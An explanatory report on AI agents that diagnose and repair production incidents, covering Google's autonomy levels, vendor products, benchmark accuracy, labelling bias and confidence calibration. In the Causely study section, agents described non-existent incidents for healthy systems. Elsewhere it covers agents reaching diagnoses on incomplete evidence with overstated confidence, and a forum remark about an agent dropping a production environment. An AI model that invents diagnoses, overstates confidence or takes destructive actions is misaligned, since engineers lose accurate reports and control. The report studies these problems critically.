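# Confidence, action records and explanation in autonomous AI operations agents

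## How operations agents investigate and repair failures

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates failures in running computer systems and, if its owner allows it, repairs them. Its main component is a large language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as a query for the last hour's error rate. A surrounding program executes the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. Companies that run large online services now give these agents work that on-call engineers used to do.

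Investigation and repair begin with an incident, an unplanned failure or degradation of a service that someone must resolve. An incident can be a total outage or a payment page that times out for one customer in ten. The on-call engineer is the person responsible for answering incidents at a given hour. Many on-call engineers work in site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google more than two decades ago.

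The engineer works from telemetry, the data that running systems produce about themselves. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as requests per second. System logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. A trace follows a single request through every service that handles it and records the time spent in each.

Root cause analysis means finding the fault that started an incident, rather than just its symptoms. When a web page is slow, for example, the fault may be in a setting that somebody changed ten minutes earlier, three services away. Mitigation means ending or reducing the harm, for instance by undoing a recent change or routing traffic away from a failing data centre. Engineers often achieve one without the other. An engineer can restore a service by restarting a program without learning why it failed, or can identify the cause and have no quick way to stop it.

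### From a fixed pipeline to an agent

Early uses of language models for this work followed a fixed procedure. In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues describe RCACopilot, a Microsoft system that matches each incident to a handler by alert type, which largely determines in advance what the system will examine. RCACopilot then aggregates runtime diagnostic information, predicts the root cause category and writes an explanation.

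An agent's model chooses each query based on the last result. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, explains why this is useful. Somarouthu's team runs the servers behind Kiro, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services. A dip in Kiro's availability might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different account and needs a different query language. Nobody can run every possible query during an incident, so the investigator has to choose the first few well and use their results to choose the rest.

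An investigation starts when an alarm fires, typically because a metric has crossed a threshold. The alarm's text is the agent's first input. The agent finds out which services the alarm concerns, what changed recently, and whether a similar alarm has fired before. It then forms hypotheses that it can check against the telemetry. To check them, it makes tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a metrics database or a deployment history, and it keeps or drops hypotheses based on the results. It then writes a diagnosis, often with a number or label called its stated confidence. Some agents go on to attempt a mitigation, which is a tool call that changes the system instead of reading from it. The agent's trajectory is the ordered sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results.

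The model's only information about the failing system comes from its training, its instructions and the results of its queries. If a query returns only part of the answer, the model has to reason without the rest.

Even with complete results, finding the cause of a failure is difficult. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, says from experience in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that the models are superhuman at reading logs and traces but still struggle to tell causation from correlation. This weakness is a problem in operations work because something unrelated has nearly always changed in a large system within a few minutes of the failure.

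### Google's AI Operator

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, Google's first responder to production alerts. When an alert arrives, the agent's harness (the ordinary software around the model) starts several investigations in parallel. The model forms hypotheses, tests them and settles on a root cause, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents. It can also draw on a catalogue of context containing "enrichers", which are deterministic signals such as an anomaly that a monitoring tool has found; "skills", which define how to mitigate particular problems; and stored example prompts that steer the investigation. An investigation uses whichever of these exist for the affected service.

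Once AI Operator finds a root cause, it selects a mitigation. After the mitigation, it waits for a predefined period and checks whether the alert has cleared. If it has, the agent stops; otherwise, it investigates again and selects a new mitigation. If it cannot find a root cause, or the case is outside its safe operating boundaries, it escalates to a human and posts its full investigation history to Google's incident platform so that the engineer does not have to start over. A shared display also shows the model's written reasoning at each step, and the engineer can comment on it or redirect the agent before it escalates.

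The loop ends when the alert clears. A cleared alert is evidence that the harm has ended, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent identified the right cause. Google assesses whether the cause was right separately, afterwards, by comparing the agent's actions with responses its engineers have verified.

An investigation can produce more text than a model handles well, so Papapanagiotou and colleagues' design uses as few tokens (the units of text a model processes) as possible at each step to keep the model from losing track of the investigation or making things up. The Kiro team ran into the same problem, and Somarouthu writes that long investigations run out of context before they fail for any other reason.

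How much AI Operator may do alone depends on a scale of five autonomy levels, which Google defines by who performs each function.

| Level | What machines do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, manual | Watch for problems | Everything after the alarm |
| L1, assisted | Watch and investigate | Approve a change, carry it out, direct the response |
| L2, partial | Watch, investigate, carry out a change once approved | Approve each change, direct the response |
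| L3, high | Watch, investigate, approve and carry out a change | Direct the response where one change is not enough |
| L4, full | All of this, including directing the response | No fixed part |

To direct the response is to work through a sequence of steps, watch what each one does to the system, and switch to another plan or undo a step that made matters worse. (Google's own table has a column headed "Mitigate" where its text speaks of approval. The two also disagree about L0: the text has humans doing everything, and the table leaves monitoring to machines.)

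L2 and L3 differ only in whether a person must approve a change. At L2, the agent investigates and proposes a plan, which it can execute only after a person explicitly approves it. At L3, the agent detects, decides and acts without approval, but only for bounded actions in well-defined scenarios, and people often just receive a notification.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, with a separate safety gate that can send an L3 action back to a human. They say it has run on thousands of incidents but do not break that number down by level. They do not place it at L4, although it rechecks and tries again, which resembles part of the L4 description. Google also runs tools at L1. One of them, Incident Hypothesis, only gives the on-call engineer a single credible lead and some steps for checking it. In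 Google's own A/B test, it cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10%.

### What a finished diagnosis looks like

The Kiro account, published in August 2026, describes one investigation. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an availability alarm fired for one of the AI models that Kiro serves. Responses to users were stalling halfway through, and monitoring software opened a ticket. A dispatcher program watches the ticket queues and starts a separate agent session for each ticket. This session went through five stages, which the team calls orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. The agent posted its diagnosis on the ticket after 13 minutes and 35 seconds.

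The ticket attributed the stalled streams to either a production bug or capacity scaling. It confirmed that customers were affected, listed the hypotheses the agent had ruled out, and recommended a next action with supporting evidence. The on-call engineer replied with one sentence, choosing between escalating the problem and addressing the bug. The agent had narrowed many possible causes to two, which is a respectable result at that hour, but it had not identified a single root cause and left the choice between the two to a person.

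The agent is the ordinary Kiro command-line tool with a set of text files around it. These files include 107 skills, each a playbook for one situation. The model always has the index in its context and opens a playbook only when a ticket matches it. The team found that putting everything into the standing instructions fails at about the tenth playbook, because the context fills up with advice about alarms that have not fired. Cheaper models handle parallel subtasks. For ambiguous judgements, the system puts the same question to models from three providers at once and collects more evidence if they disagree.

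Almost all of the agent's tool calls (96.9%) only read data. Its credentials for the AWS accounts are read-only, and the engineer decides what to do. This is roughly L1 on Google's scale.

Somarouthu's second case better shows what the reading can achieve. A week earlier, an alarm on another new model had seemed to indicate a capacity shortage across the whole model. The agent matched each stream error to its routing record by request ID and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the cells, the isolated groups of servers that share the traffic. This left the hypothesis that the cells had uneven quotas, and checking it exposed a latent bug in an upstream system. An engineer could have done the same matching by hand, though probably not across dozens of accounts in the middle of the night on a weekend. The team chose to publish both cases, which concern a product its employer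 sells, and they show what a good run looks like but not how common good runs are.

### What companies have deployed by December 2026

Several vendors now sell operations agents, and most of what is known about the products comes from the vendors. AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026, describing it as a teammate that "resolves and proactively prevents incidents". On its product page, AWS claims less about repair, saying that the agent investigates incidents autonomously and provides a root cause analysis and mitigation steps. In its coverage of the release, InfoQ (2026) noted that many developers in a popular Reddit thread questioned the lack of an accountability model. One asked whether this was the same agent that had dropped a production environment the month before. A forum comment is not evidence about the product, but it shows what prospective users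 worry about.

AWS presented a successor, AWS Ops Agent, at re:Invent in December 2026. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, a machine-written news item, reports that the agent is generally available, reviews changes before they reach production, and helps investigate and resolve issues. According to GameBusiness.jp's *障害が起きる前にコードの変更を止める、AWSの運用AIエージェントが「AWS Ops Agent」に進化* (2026), it carries out recovery procedures one step at a time, with a person's approval. This is L2 in Google's terms.

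Other vendors made announcements in the same week. Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring software, released its own agents on 1 December and claims that they link every finding to its source. New Relic, another monitoring company, has connected its agent to AWS's so that the two can exchange telemetry, change histories and access policies during an investigation. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution* describes the connection as a public preview.

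NeuBird AI made the boldest claim. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the company's new product uses an agent as incident commander, which directs the response and brings people in when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president said that the agent can build a security patch and help roll it out, under the customer's approvals, "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds". A person could not give those approvals within milliseconds, and the president was speaking to a paid media partner of the conference.

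If the companies' descriptions are accurate, automated investigation is in general use, but most repairs still need a person's approval. Google's L3 operation for minor incidents is the clearest exception.

### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. An online shop's checkout service calls a payments service, which keeps its data in a database. The payments service holds a fixed number of open database connections, and a request has to wait if none are free. An operations agent monitors the shop and is allowed to undo configuration changes without approval, which puts it at L3.

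| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:02 | Configuration change C-118 cuts the payments service's database connections from 50 to 5 |
| 14:03 | Deployment D-42 changes the checkout service |
| 14:05 | Checkout slows |
| 14:11 | The agent names C-118 as the cause, with confidence 0.9 |
| 14:12 | The agent undoes C-118 |
| 14:14 | Latency recovers |

Between 14:05 and 14:11 the agent queries the change history system. Like many such systems, it returns long lists a page at a time, and the agent receives only the first page, which includes C-118 but not D-42. The page looks like a complete list, so the agent proceeds as if it had every recent change.

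C-118 is a plausible cause. It came three minutes before the slowdown, and cutting connections tenfold is a well-understood way to make requests queue. But D-42 came after C-118 and changed the service that slowed down. An engineer who saw both changes would have wanted to rule one out, but the agent never compared them. The recovery at 14:14 supports C-118 as the cause but does not prove it. For example, the new checkout code might have been making demands on the payments service that 50 connections could handle and 5 could not.

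The ticket lists a cause, a confidence figure of 0.9 and an action, and shows that the shop is working again. Three questions remain: whether the agent was right about the cause, what the 0.9 meant when the agent had seen only one of the two relevant changes, and whether anyone could later establish why it undid C-118, including that it had never seen D-42.

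## What counts as a correct diagnosis, and how often agents reach one

A stated confidence of 0.9 is a claim that the diagnosis is probably correct, and checking that claim requires a definition of "correct". Engineers and researchers use the word for at least five different things, and an agent can get some of them right and others wrong in the same incident.

| To be correct, the agent must give | In the invented incident |
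| --- | --- |
| The faulty component | The payments service, or perhaps the checkout service |
| The type of fault | Too few database connections for the demand |
| The triggering change | C-118, or C-118 and D-42 together |
| The causal path | Payments has 5 connections, its requests queue for them, and checkout waits for payments |
| A repair that works | Undoing C-118 |

The agent's repair worked, and "too few connections for the demand" is true whether or not D-42 played a part. The faulty component and the trigger are less certain. If D-42 made checkout send far more requests, many engineers would call checkout the faulty component and payments only the place where the queue formed.

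Which definition matters depends on who will use the diagnosis. At 14:12 the on-call engineer needs a repair. The next morning, knowing that the repair worked isn't enough for the team behind C-118 to decide whether it can safely make the change again, or for the checkout team to tell whether D-42 has a bug.

### Why recovery does not prove the cause

The shop ran under four combinations of connections and checkout code that day, although one of them lasted only a minute.

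| | 50 connections | 5 connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old checkout code | Healthy, until 14:02 | No slowdown, but only from 14:02 to 14:03 |
| New checkout code (D-42) | Healthy, from 14:14 | Slow, from 14:05 |

With the new checkout code, the shop was slow on 5 connections and healthy on 50. This is good evidence that the slowdown wouldn't have happened without the cut in connections, but it doesn't show whether the cut alone was enough to cause it. To find out, an engineer would have to compare the old and new code on 5 connections. The old code ran that way for only a minute, which may be too short for a queue to build up. If the old code would have run normally on 5 connections, the slowdown required both changes, and undoing D-42 would also have ended it.

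Even the weaker conclusion assumes that nothing else changed between 14:12 and 14:14. Traffic may have fallen, or the undo may have restarted the payments service and cleared an unrelated fault. An engineer could settle most of this by running the old checkout code on 5 connections in a test environment under normal traffic.

### How often agents are right

Researchers avoid much of this ambiguity by injecting a known fault into a test system, recording the telemetry, and scoring the agent's answer against that fault. Four studies from 2026 use injected faults, and each defines a correct answer in its own way.

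*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 754 cases, with 57 types of fault injected into two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41. It includes recordings of what 12 diagnostic tools returned in each case, so every agent can choose its own queries and still investigate the same incident. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies 5,000 trajectories from running each of ten combinations of model and agent software on 500 cases from an existing benchmark, RCABench. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares published agents with much simpler ones on 90 cases pooled from eight public datasets. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) analyses errors on OpenRCA, a benchmark with telemetry from a bank, a telecoms system and an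 online market.

| Study | A correct answer names | Models | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Component and fault type | Eleven, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-5.1 | 21–78% (shop), 25–68% (ticket site) |
| Lu and colleagues | Service | Qwen3.5-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43–90% |
| Bi and colleagues | Service, running copy of a service, or machine | Six, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | On mid-tier models: 65–77% (simple agents), 16–53% (published agents) |
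| Gopal and Krishnan | Whichever the case asks for of component, reason and start time (within 60 seconds) | Mainly GPT-5.2 | 11–29% (OpenRCA's own agent) |

The models and test systems also differ between rows, so the definition explains only part of the spread. The definition's effect is easier to see within a single study. On the shop, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of Wang and colleagues' cases, the right fault type in 69%, and both in 68%. On the ticket site, Qwen3.5-Plus named the right fault type in 79% of cases but the right component in only 67%, partly because a failing database produces errors in the logs of every service that uses it.

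OpenRCA is stricter about incidents with two causes. An answer that lists the wrong number of causes scores zero, so if both changes were needed to cause the slowdown in the invented incident, naming only C-118 would score zero. However, OpenRCA gives the agent the number of causes, which an on-call engineer never knows in advance.

Accuracy also varies widely with the kind of fault. On the ticket site, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the cases that Wang and colleagues had graded easy, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard cases are performance faults, such as network delay, in which every service can look healthy. An exhausted pool of database connections, as in the invented incident, is among the easy faults. A single accuracy figure for GPT-5 would therefore be a poor guide to its performance on the hard faults or on the others.

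### Right answers with missing evidence

An agent can name the right fault without having seen the evidence for it. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues had annotators list the facts an investigator would need to confirm the cause in each case, including those for alternative routes to the same conclusion.

One case involves a service that receives no traffic. Kubernetes, the software that runs both applications, sends a service's traffic to pods (running copies of a program) whose labels match the service's "selector". A mismatch between the two cuts the service off. The annotators identified four facts:

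- M1: the service has no pods to send traffic to.
- M2: the selector has a certain value.
- M3: the pods carry certain labels.
- M4: a configuration file shows both the selector and the labels.

The evidence is complete when the agent has established M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3. An agent that establishes only M1 and M2 gets a coverage score of (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75, and its evidence counts as incomplete. This happened in a real run on a similar case. The agent saw that the selector was "shipping_service" and correctly reported a mismatch, but it never looked up the pods' label, "shippingservice". The agent in the invented incident similarly saw only one of the two changes.

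By this standard, GPT-5 reached a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket site cases. It was correct in 68% of cases on each site, so nearly half of its correct answers lacked some of the required evidence. Smaller models sometimes collected all the evidence and still gave the wrong answer, as Qwen3-14B did in 21.7% of the shop cases.

The standard is strict, and Wang and colleagues checked it by reading 100 correct but incomplete runs from three models. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a telltale log line or event without tracing it to the setting that caused it. In 22, the evidence still fitted more than one fault, and the agent guessed. In the other 5, the agent had found a valid route that the annotators had missed. The agents in the 73 runs had some basis for their answers, since a telltale log line often goes with one particular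 fault, but they had not confirmed what needed repairing. The 22 guesses are more troubling for anyone who relies on a confidence figure.

Lu and colleagues examined the causal path. They mapped the route by which each fault spread from service to service and compared it with the route that the agent described, using a score called edge F1. If E is the set of links the agent reports and E* is the set of true links, then

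edge F1 = 2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|).

The edge score measures how accurately an agent describes the spread of a fault. An agent that reports three links, two of which are among the three true ones, scores 0.67. No combination of model and software averaged more than 0.67, even on the cases where it had named the right service. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same software raised the share of correctly named services from 79.2% to 90.0%, but raised the edge score on those correct cases only from 0.66 to 0.67.

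The same software made 154 wrong diagnoses across the two models. In 54% of Sonnet's failures and 68% of Qwen's, the agent never tested the link it claimed between services. In 26% of Sonnet's and 52% of Qwen's, it did not compare the incident with a healthy period before it. Sonnet's most common error, in 86% of its failures, was to misread the telemetry about a service's role, which can lead the agent to blame the service making a call for a fault in the one answering it, or the reverse.

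### What makes an agent more accurate

Elaborate agents often do worse than simple ones. Bi and colleagues compared five published agents, whose programs fix part of the investigation in advance, with three simple harnesses that leave the model's choices open. The first harness makes a single call to the model with a prepared package of evidence, the second lets the model write its own database queries, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. All three beat every published agent on average. Codex scored highest, at 77%, but its average covers two models while most of the others cover three, because Bi and colleagues did not run Codex on Claude Haiku 5.5. Older statistical methods scored 6% to 39%, and random guessing would score 5.5%.

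In one case, an inventory service stopped receiving requests, and the cart service that depends on it began to log refused connections. FoA, a published agent, followed a built-in procedure with no step for reading logs and identified the cart service as the cause. The three simple harnesses all used the log lines and identified the inventory service.

Bi and colleagues did not rerun any agent without its fixed steps, so they cannot say that the steps caused the difference. Gopal and Krishnan ran this test on their own agent. Removing its five-step procedure raised the share of fully correct cases from 14.1% to 28.2% on one deployment of the online market, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Much of the harm seems to have come from an instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly, since deleting only that instruction raised the share to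 24.4% in a single run. An agent with a similar preference among changes would favour C-118 over D-42 only because C-118 came a minute earlier.

The evidence for giving agents knowledge of the particular system is firmer. Gopal and Krishnan had a model write rules from an analysis of diagnosed cases on one deployment, then gave those rules to the agent on a sister deployment. The agent's score there rose from 14.1% to 35.9%, and this gain remained after correction. The method requires a set of incidents whose causes are already known.

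General coding agents may also collect better evidence. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a basic loop on the ticket site, where it was correct in 55% of cases and had complete evidence in 38%. When they ran it inside Codex with the same tools and tool-call limit, it was correct in 67% and had complete evidence in 81%, but used about 60% more tokens.

Stronger models also help, and their results vary less between runs. With Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol named the right component first in 87.0% of Bi and colleagues' cases and GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%, compared with 68.9% for the weaker GPT-6 Luna. Bi and colleagues ran Luna and Sol three times on every case with the two harnesses that let the model make repeated queries. Luna was right in some runs and wrong in others on about a third of the cases, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol.

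These are the newest models in the four studies. Bi and colleagues say their budget ruled out Fable, Opus and Argon, the frontier models from Anthropic and Google. The other three studies used older models, so their scores may understate what current ones can do. But the 87% score is for naming the component, and none of the four studies tests a GPT-6 model on fault type, causal path or completeness of evidence. Bi and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, has added a suite of root cause tasks called ITBench-AA to its index, which should bring more scores for new models.

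### Diagnosing incidents that do not exist

Every case in those four studies contains a fault. In production, alarms also fire when nothing is wrong, and then the correct diagnosis is that there is no incident.

Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested this on a small scale. They work for Causely, which sells software that maintains a map of causes and effects in a customer's systems, and their study measures how much that software helps. They asked each of four agents three questions about a demonstration application that was running normally. Without the software, Codex and one version of HolmesGPT, an agent built for operations work, each described a non-existent incident in two out of three runs, and the other two agents never did. There were four wrong answers out of 12 without the software and one with it.

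The individual mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Codex blamed connection errors on a restart that had happened 74 minutes earlier. HolmesGPT tried to test a connection but couldn't, because a command-line program was missing from its own working directory. It concluded that the checkout service was not responding and described the damage to other services. Codex had been asked for the root cause of the supposed incident, which encourages a false answer, but an alarm does much the same.

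Twelve answers are too few to establish how often agents invent causes for false alarms, and the company that scored them sells the remedy. But even a moderate rate would matter. Suppose an agent receives 100 alarms, half of them false. It diagnoses 80% of the real incidents correctly and the rest wrongly, and it invents a cause for half of the false alarms. Of its 75 diagnoses, 40 (53%) are right, while a team that knew only its benchmark score would expect 80%.

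### Where the correct answers come from

A case's label, the recorded correct answer, can be a poor basis for scoring even when researchers injected the fault themselves. Bi and colleagues screened 542 public cases and rejected 194. The most common reasons were that the period before the fault was already abnormal (69 cases) and that neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry (56 cases). On one OpenRCA deployment, Gopal and Krishnan found a median gap of 26.6 minutes between faults. Each case covers a 30-minute window, so many windows contain traces of a neighbouring fault. An agent that identifies the neighbouring fault gets no credit, even though that fault is real.

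A production team has no injected fault to consult, so someone has to work out what happened. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google sorts the resulting labels into three tiers:

- Bronze labels come from programs that apply rules of thumb.
- Silver labels also come from programs, but Google calibrates them against gold labels and sets a minimum quality.
- Gold labels have a human expert's verification.

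Google regularly reviews a varied sample of incidents by hand to produce new gold labels. It uses these to estimate the agent's true precision (the share of its answers that are correct) rather than its observed precision (the share that match imperfect labels).

An agent's rate of agreement with the labels can be lower or higher than its true accuracy. If an agent is right 80% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong for unrelated reasons, the agent will match the label in only about 72% of cases. If the labelling program makes the same mistakes as the agent, the agent will look better than it is. In the invented incident, a labelling program might assume that the cause was the last change undone before the recovery. It would record C-118, and the agent would match that label because its own action had produced the label.

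Google collects gold labels when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. A program suggests which mitigations the responders applied, and the engineer accepts, modifies or rejects the suggestion. When Google tests an agent, it counts a mitigation as correct only if the details match exactly, including the program and version to roll back. This is a demanding test of the repair, but the labels don't record what caused the incident. For the invented incident, a gold label of "undid C-118" would be accurate but would omit D-42.

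Labels that depend on engineers accepting a diagnosis can also overstate accuracy, because an engineer who sees a plausible answer when the service is working again has little reason to look for a different one. Suppose an agent is right with probability p, and engineers accept all of its right answers and a fraction a of its wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is then p + (1 − p)a. If the agent is right 70% of the time and engineers accept half of its wrong answers, its measured accuracy is 85%.

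The stated confidence could make this worse. Engineers may be more willing to accept a wrong answer marked 0.9 than one marked 0.5, and their labels would then make the agent's high confidence look justified. An engineer who saw "C-118, 0.9" next to a healthy shop would probably accept it, and the team would count it as a correct diagnosis at 0.9.

Research labels can have the same problem. Lu and colleagues had two reviewers accept or reject each of their maps of how faults spread. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the maps, but each accepted about 97%, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.59. The maps may well be accurate, but the high agreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

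A team can measure the bias by having engineers diagnose a sample of incidents without seeing the agent's answer, including incidents where a colleague accepted that answer. Google's manual reviews could do this if the reviewers work blind. The team can use the sample to estimate a, then calculate the true accuracy from the measured accuracy m as p = (m − a)/(1 − a). With m = 0.85 and a = 0.5, p is the original 0.7.

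## What a stated confidence means and how its calibration is measured

A team with reliable labels can compare them with the confidence figures its agent gave. First it has to know which claim each figure was about. The ticket for the invented incident named C-118 as the cause with confidence 0.9, and an engineer could read this in at least four ways:

- The fault is in the payments service.
- C-118 caused the slowdown.
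- The evidence for C-118 is strong.
- Undoing C-118 will end the slowdown.

These claims can deserve different confidence figures. Undoing C-118 would end the slowdown even if D-42 helped to cause it, so an agent could be 90% sure that undoing C-118 will work and only 50% sure that C-118 was the whole cause. Being more sure of the cause than of the repair would usually be inconsistent, because if C-118 alone caused the slowdown, undoing it should work unless the change did lasting damage, such as corrupting data.

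Calibration can depend heavily on which claim the confidence refers to. If GPT-5 had stated a confidence of 0.86 for every answer on the *Cloud-OpsBench* shop, that figure would have matched its accuracy in naming the component, but exceeded its accuracy in naming both the component and the fault type by 18 percentage points.

Strength of evidence is a different kind of quantity from the probability of being right. A common measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Turning this into a probability also requires a starting point:

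odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the evidence is nine times as probable if C-118 caused the slowdown as it is if C-118 did not. If the probability that C-118 was the cause was 0.5 before the agent looked, it is now 0.9. If changes like C-118 cause only one slowdown in ten, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the probability is now 0.5. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so an agent that reports its strength as "0.9" could mislead a reader who takes the figure as a probability.

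### Probabilities, scores and labels

A number between 0 and 1 may also be a ranking score, which only puts hypotheses or diagnoses in order. If an agent scores two diagnoses 0.9 and 0.6, halving the scores to 0.45 and 0.3 leaves the order unchanged. Halving a probability changes its meaning, because 0.9 means that nine in ten such diagnoses should be right and 0.45 means that fewer than half should be. An engineer can therefore use ranking scores to decide which hypothesis to check first, but not to judge whether the top one is worth acting on.

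A label such as "high", "medium" or "low" is even less precise. A team can count how often its agent's "high" diagnoses are right and, after enough incidents, learn how much to trust the label. But nobody can say the agent was overconfident at "high" unless someone has defined the label as a range of probabilities.

When an agent gives confidences for several hypotheses, they should sum to one only if exactly one of the hypotheses must be true. Operations hypotheses often fail this test because two faults can combine. Suppose an engineer who had seen both changes in the invented incident assigned these probabilities, which are also invented:

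| What caused the slowdown | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| C-118 alone | 0.55 |
| D-42 alone | 0.05 |
| C-118 and D-42 together | 0.35 |
| Something else | 0.05 |

The four rows exclude one another and cover every possibility, so their probabilities sum to one. The probability that C-118 played a part is 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90, and the probability that D-42 did is 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40. These two probabilities can sum to more than one, here 1.30, because both claims can be true at once.

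The "something else" row also matters because an agent that scales its figures to sum to one over only the hypotheses it thought of gives no probability to a cause it missed. The agent in the invented incident could not have listed D-42, but it could have reserved some probability for causes it had not found.

### Where the figure comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) call this verbalised confidence in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The model writes "0.9" as text, like the rest of its diagnosis, without looking up how often it was right before. The method works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. However, Lin and colleagues cite early evidence that tuning a model on human preferences can make these figures less reliable and more overconfident.

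Another source is the model's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one, and a program can read these probabilities if the model's provider exposes them. They measure how likely the model was to write particular words, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose "C-118" and "the 14:02 configuration change" refer to the same change, and the model would write the first half the time and the second 40% of the time. It names the same cause 90% of the time, but neither wording has a probability above 50%. Longer answers also tend to have lower total probabilities. A 20-token answer in which every token has probability 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.36. Adjusting for length reduces this problem but, according to Lin and colleagues, does not remove it.

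A program can also run the investigation several times and count how often the runs agree. If nine runs in ten name C-118, the confidence is 0.9. The program has to decide which answers count as the same, and this is harder for repairs than for statements. "Undo C-118" and "set the connections back to 50" describe nearly the same action, while "restart payments" and "restart the payments database" look alike but could have very different consequences. Repeating whole investigations also takes a lot of computation. Above all, agreement only reveals errors that vary between runs. If the change history system returned the same incomplete first page every time, all ten runs could name C-118 without any of them retrieving D-42.

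A separate estimator is a second model that reads the investigation and predicts whether the diagnosis is right. It may be another language model or a statistical model fitted to the agent's past investigations with known outcomes. A team can fit the statistical model only once the agent has a record of such investigations.

The last common source is a rule-based score, which ordinary software calculates from a checklist. A rule might give 0.5 to any change within ten minutes of the alarm and add 0.4 if the change has a known way of causing the symptom. C-118 would score 0.9. Because somebody chose the 0.5 and the 0.4, the total is only a ranking score until a team compares such totals with outcomes, even though it looks like a probability.

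Multiplying an agent's confidences in the individual steps of an investigation can give the wrong confidence for the whole, even if each step's figure is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, that states 0.5 for each. The product is 0.25, but the true chance that the whole investigation succeeds is 0.5 if the steps succeed or fail together, and 0 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. An operations agent's steps often share a data source, so one incomplete reply can spoil several of them. Multiplying also ignores the possibility that a later step repairs an earlier mistake, although many agents repeat a failed query or drop a bad hypothesis.

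Even a well-calibrated confidence figure combines different kinds of doubt. A confidence of 0.6 may mean that the complete telemetry fits two causes about equally well, or that one database did not respond. In the second case, the agent could query the database again. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent cannot determine the right response from a single number, and they treat noisy or partial tool results as a source of uncertainty separate from the model's own lack of knowledge.

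### What suppliers say their confidence means

Four suppliers' accounts of their own products show how little a customer may learn about a confidence label or figure. Microsoft's *Deep Investigation* describes a mode in which its operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, tests two to four hypotheses. *Investigate Issues*, from the monitoring company Datadog, covers Bits Investigation. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) recounts one incident that its Assistant Investigations tool diagnosed. A post on AWS's developer blog explains how DevOps Agent classifies its findings.

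| Product | What the agent attaches to a diagnosis | What the supplier says it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Azure SRE Agent | Validated, Invalidated or Inconclusive, for each hypothesis | The evidence supports the hypothesis, rules it out, or does neither |
| AWS DevOps Agent | "Root cause", "cause" or "hypothesis", for each finding | How the finding connects to the incident |
| Grafana Assistant Investigations | A number, such as 0.91, and a score for each hypothesis | No definition |
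| Datadog Bits Investigation | A conclusion, or the mark "inconclusive" | Whether the data can support a defensible conclusion |

None of the four accounts includes calibration data, that is, how often diagnoses with a given label or number turned out to be right.

Microsoft defines its labels most clearly, but its agent can label a hypothesis "Validated" when evidence supports it and a rival remains untested. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent investigates why a Java program uses too much memory. It validates the hypothesis that the program's memory setting is too close to the container's limit, and invalidates the hypothesis that a recent release caused a leak, because there was no recent release. A third hypothesis, that memory is growing elsewhere in the container, stays inconclusive because the metrics are unavailable. The agent still recommends changing the setting or the limit.

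The label can also apply to a broader claim than the diagnosis. An example in Microsoft's *Root Cause Analysis* marks "Database overloaded" as validated, with the database at 98% of its capacity and queries taking four times as long as usual. The agent then names a missing index on one table as the root cause. The database was scanning all 2.1 million rows of that table, which supports the diagnosis, but the diagnosis has no label of its own.

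Azure SRE Agent can confirm "one or more root causes", so if Microsoft attached probabilities to the agent's hypotheses, they would not need to sum to one. An investigation can also finish without confirming any root cause. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, users should expect at least one validated or inconclusive hypothesis, followed by a conclusion with recommended actions.

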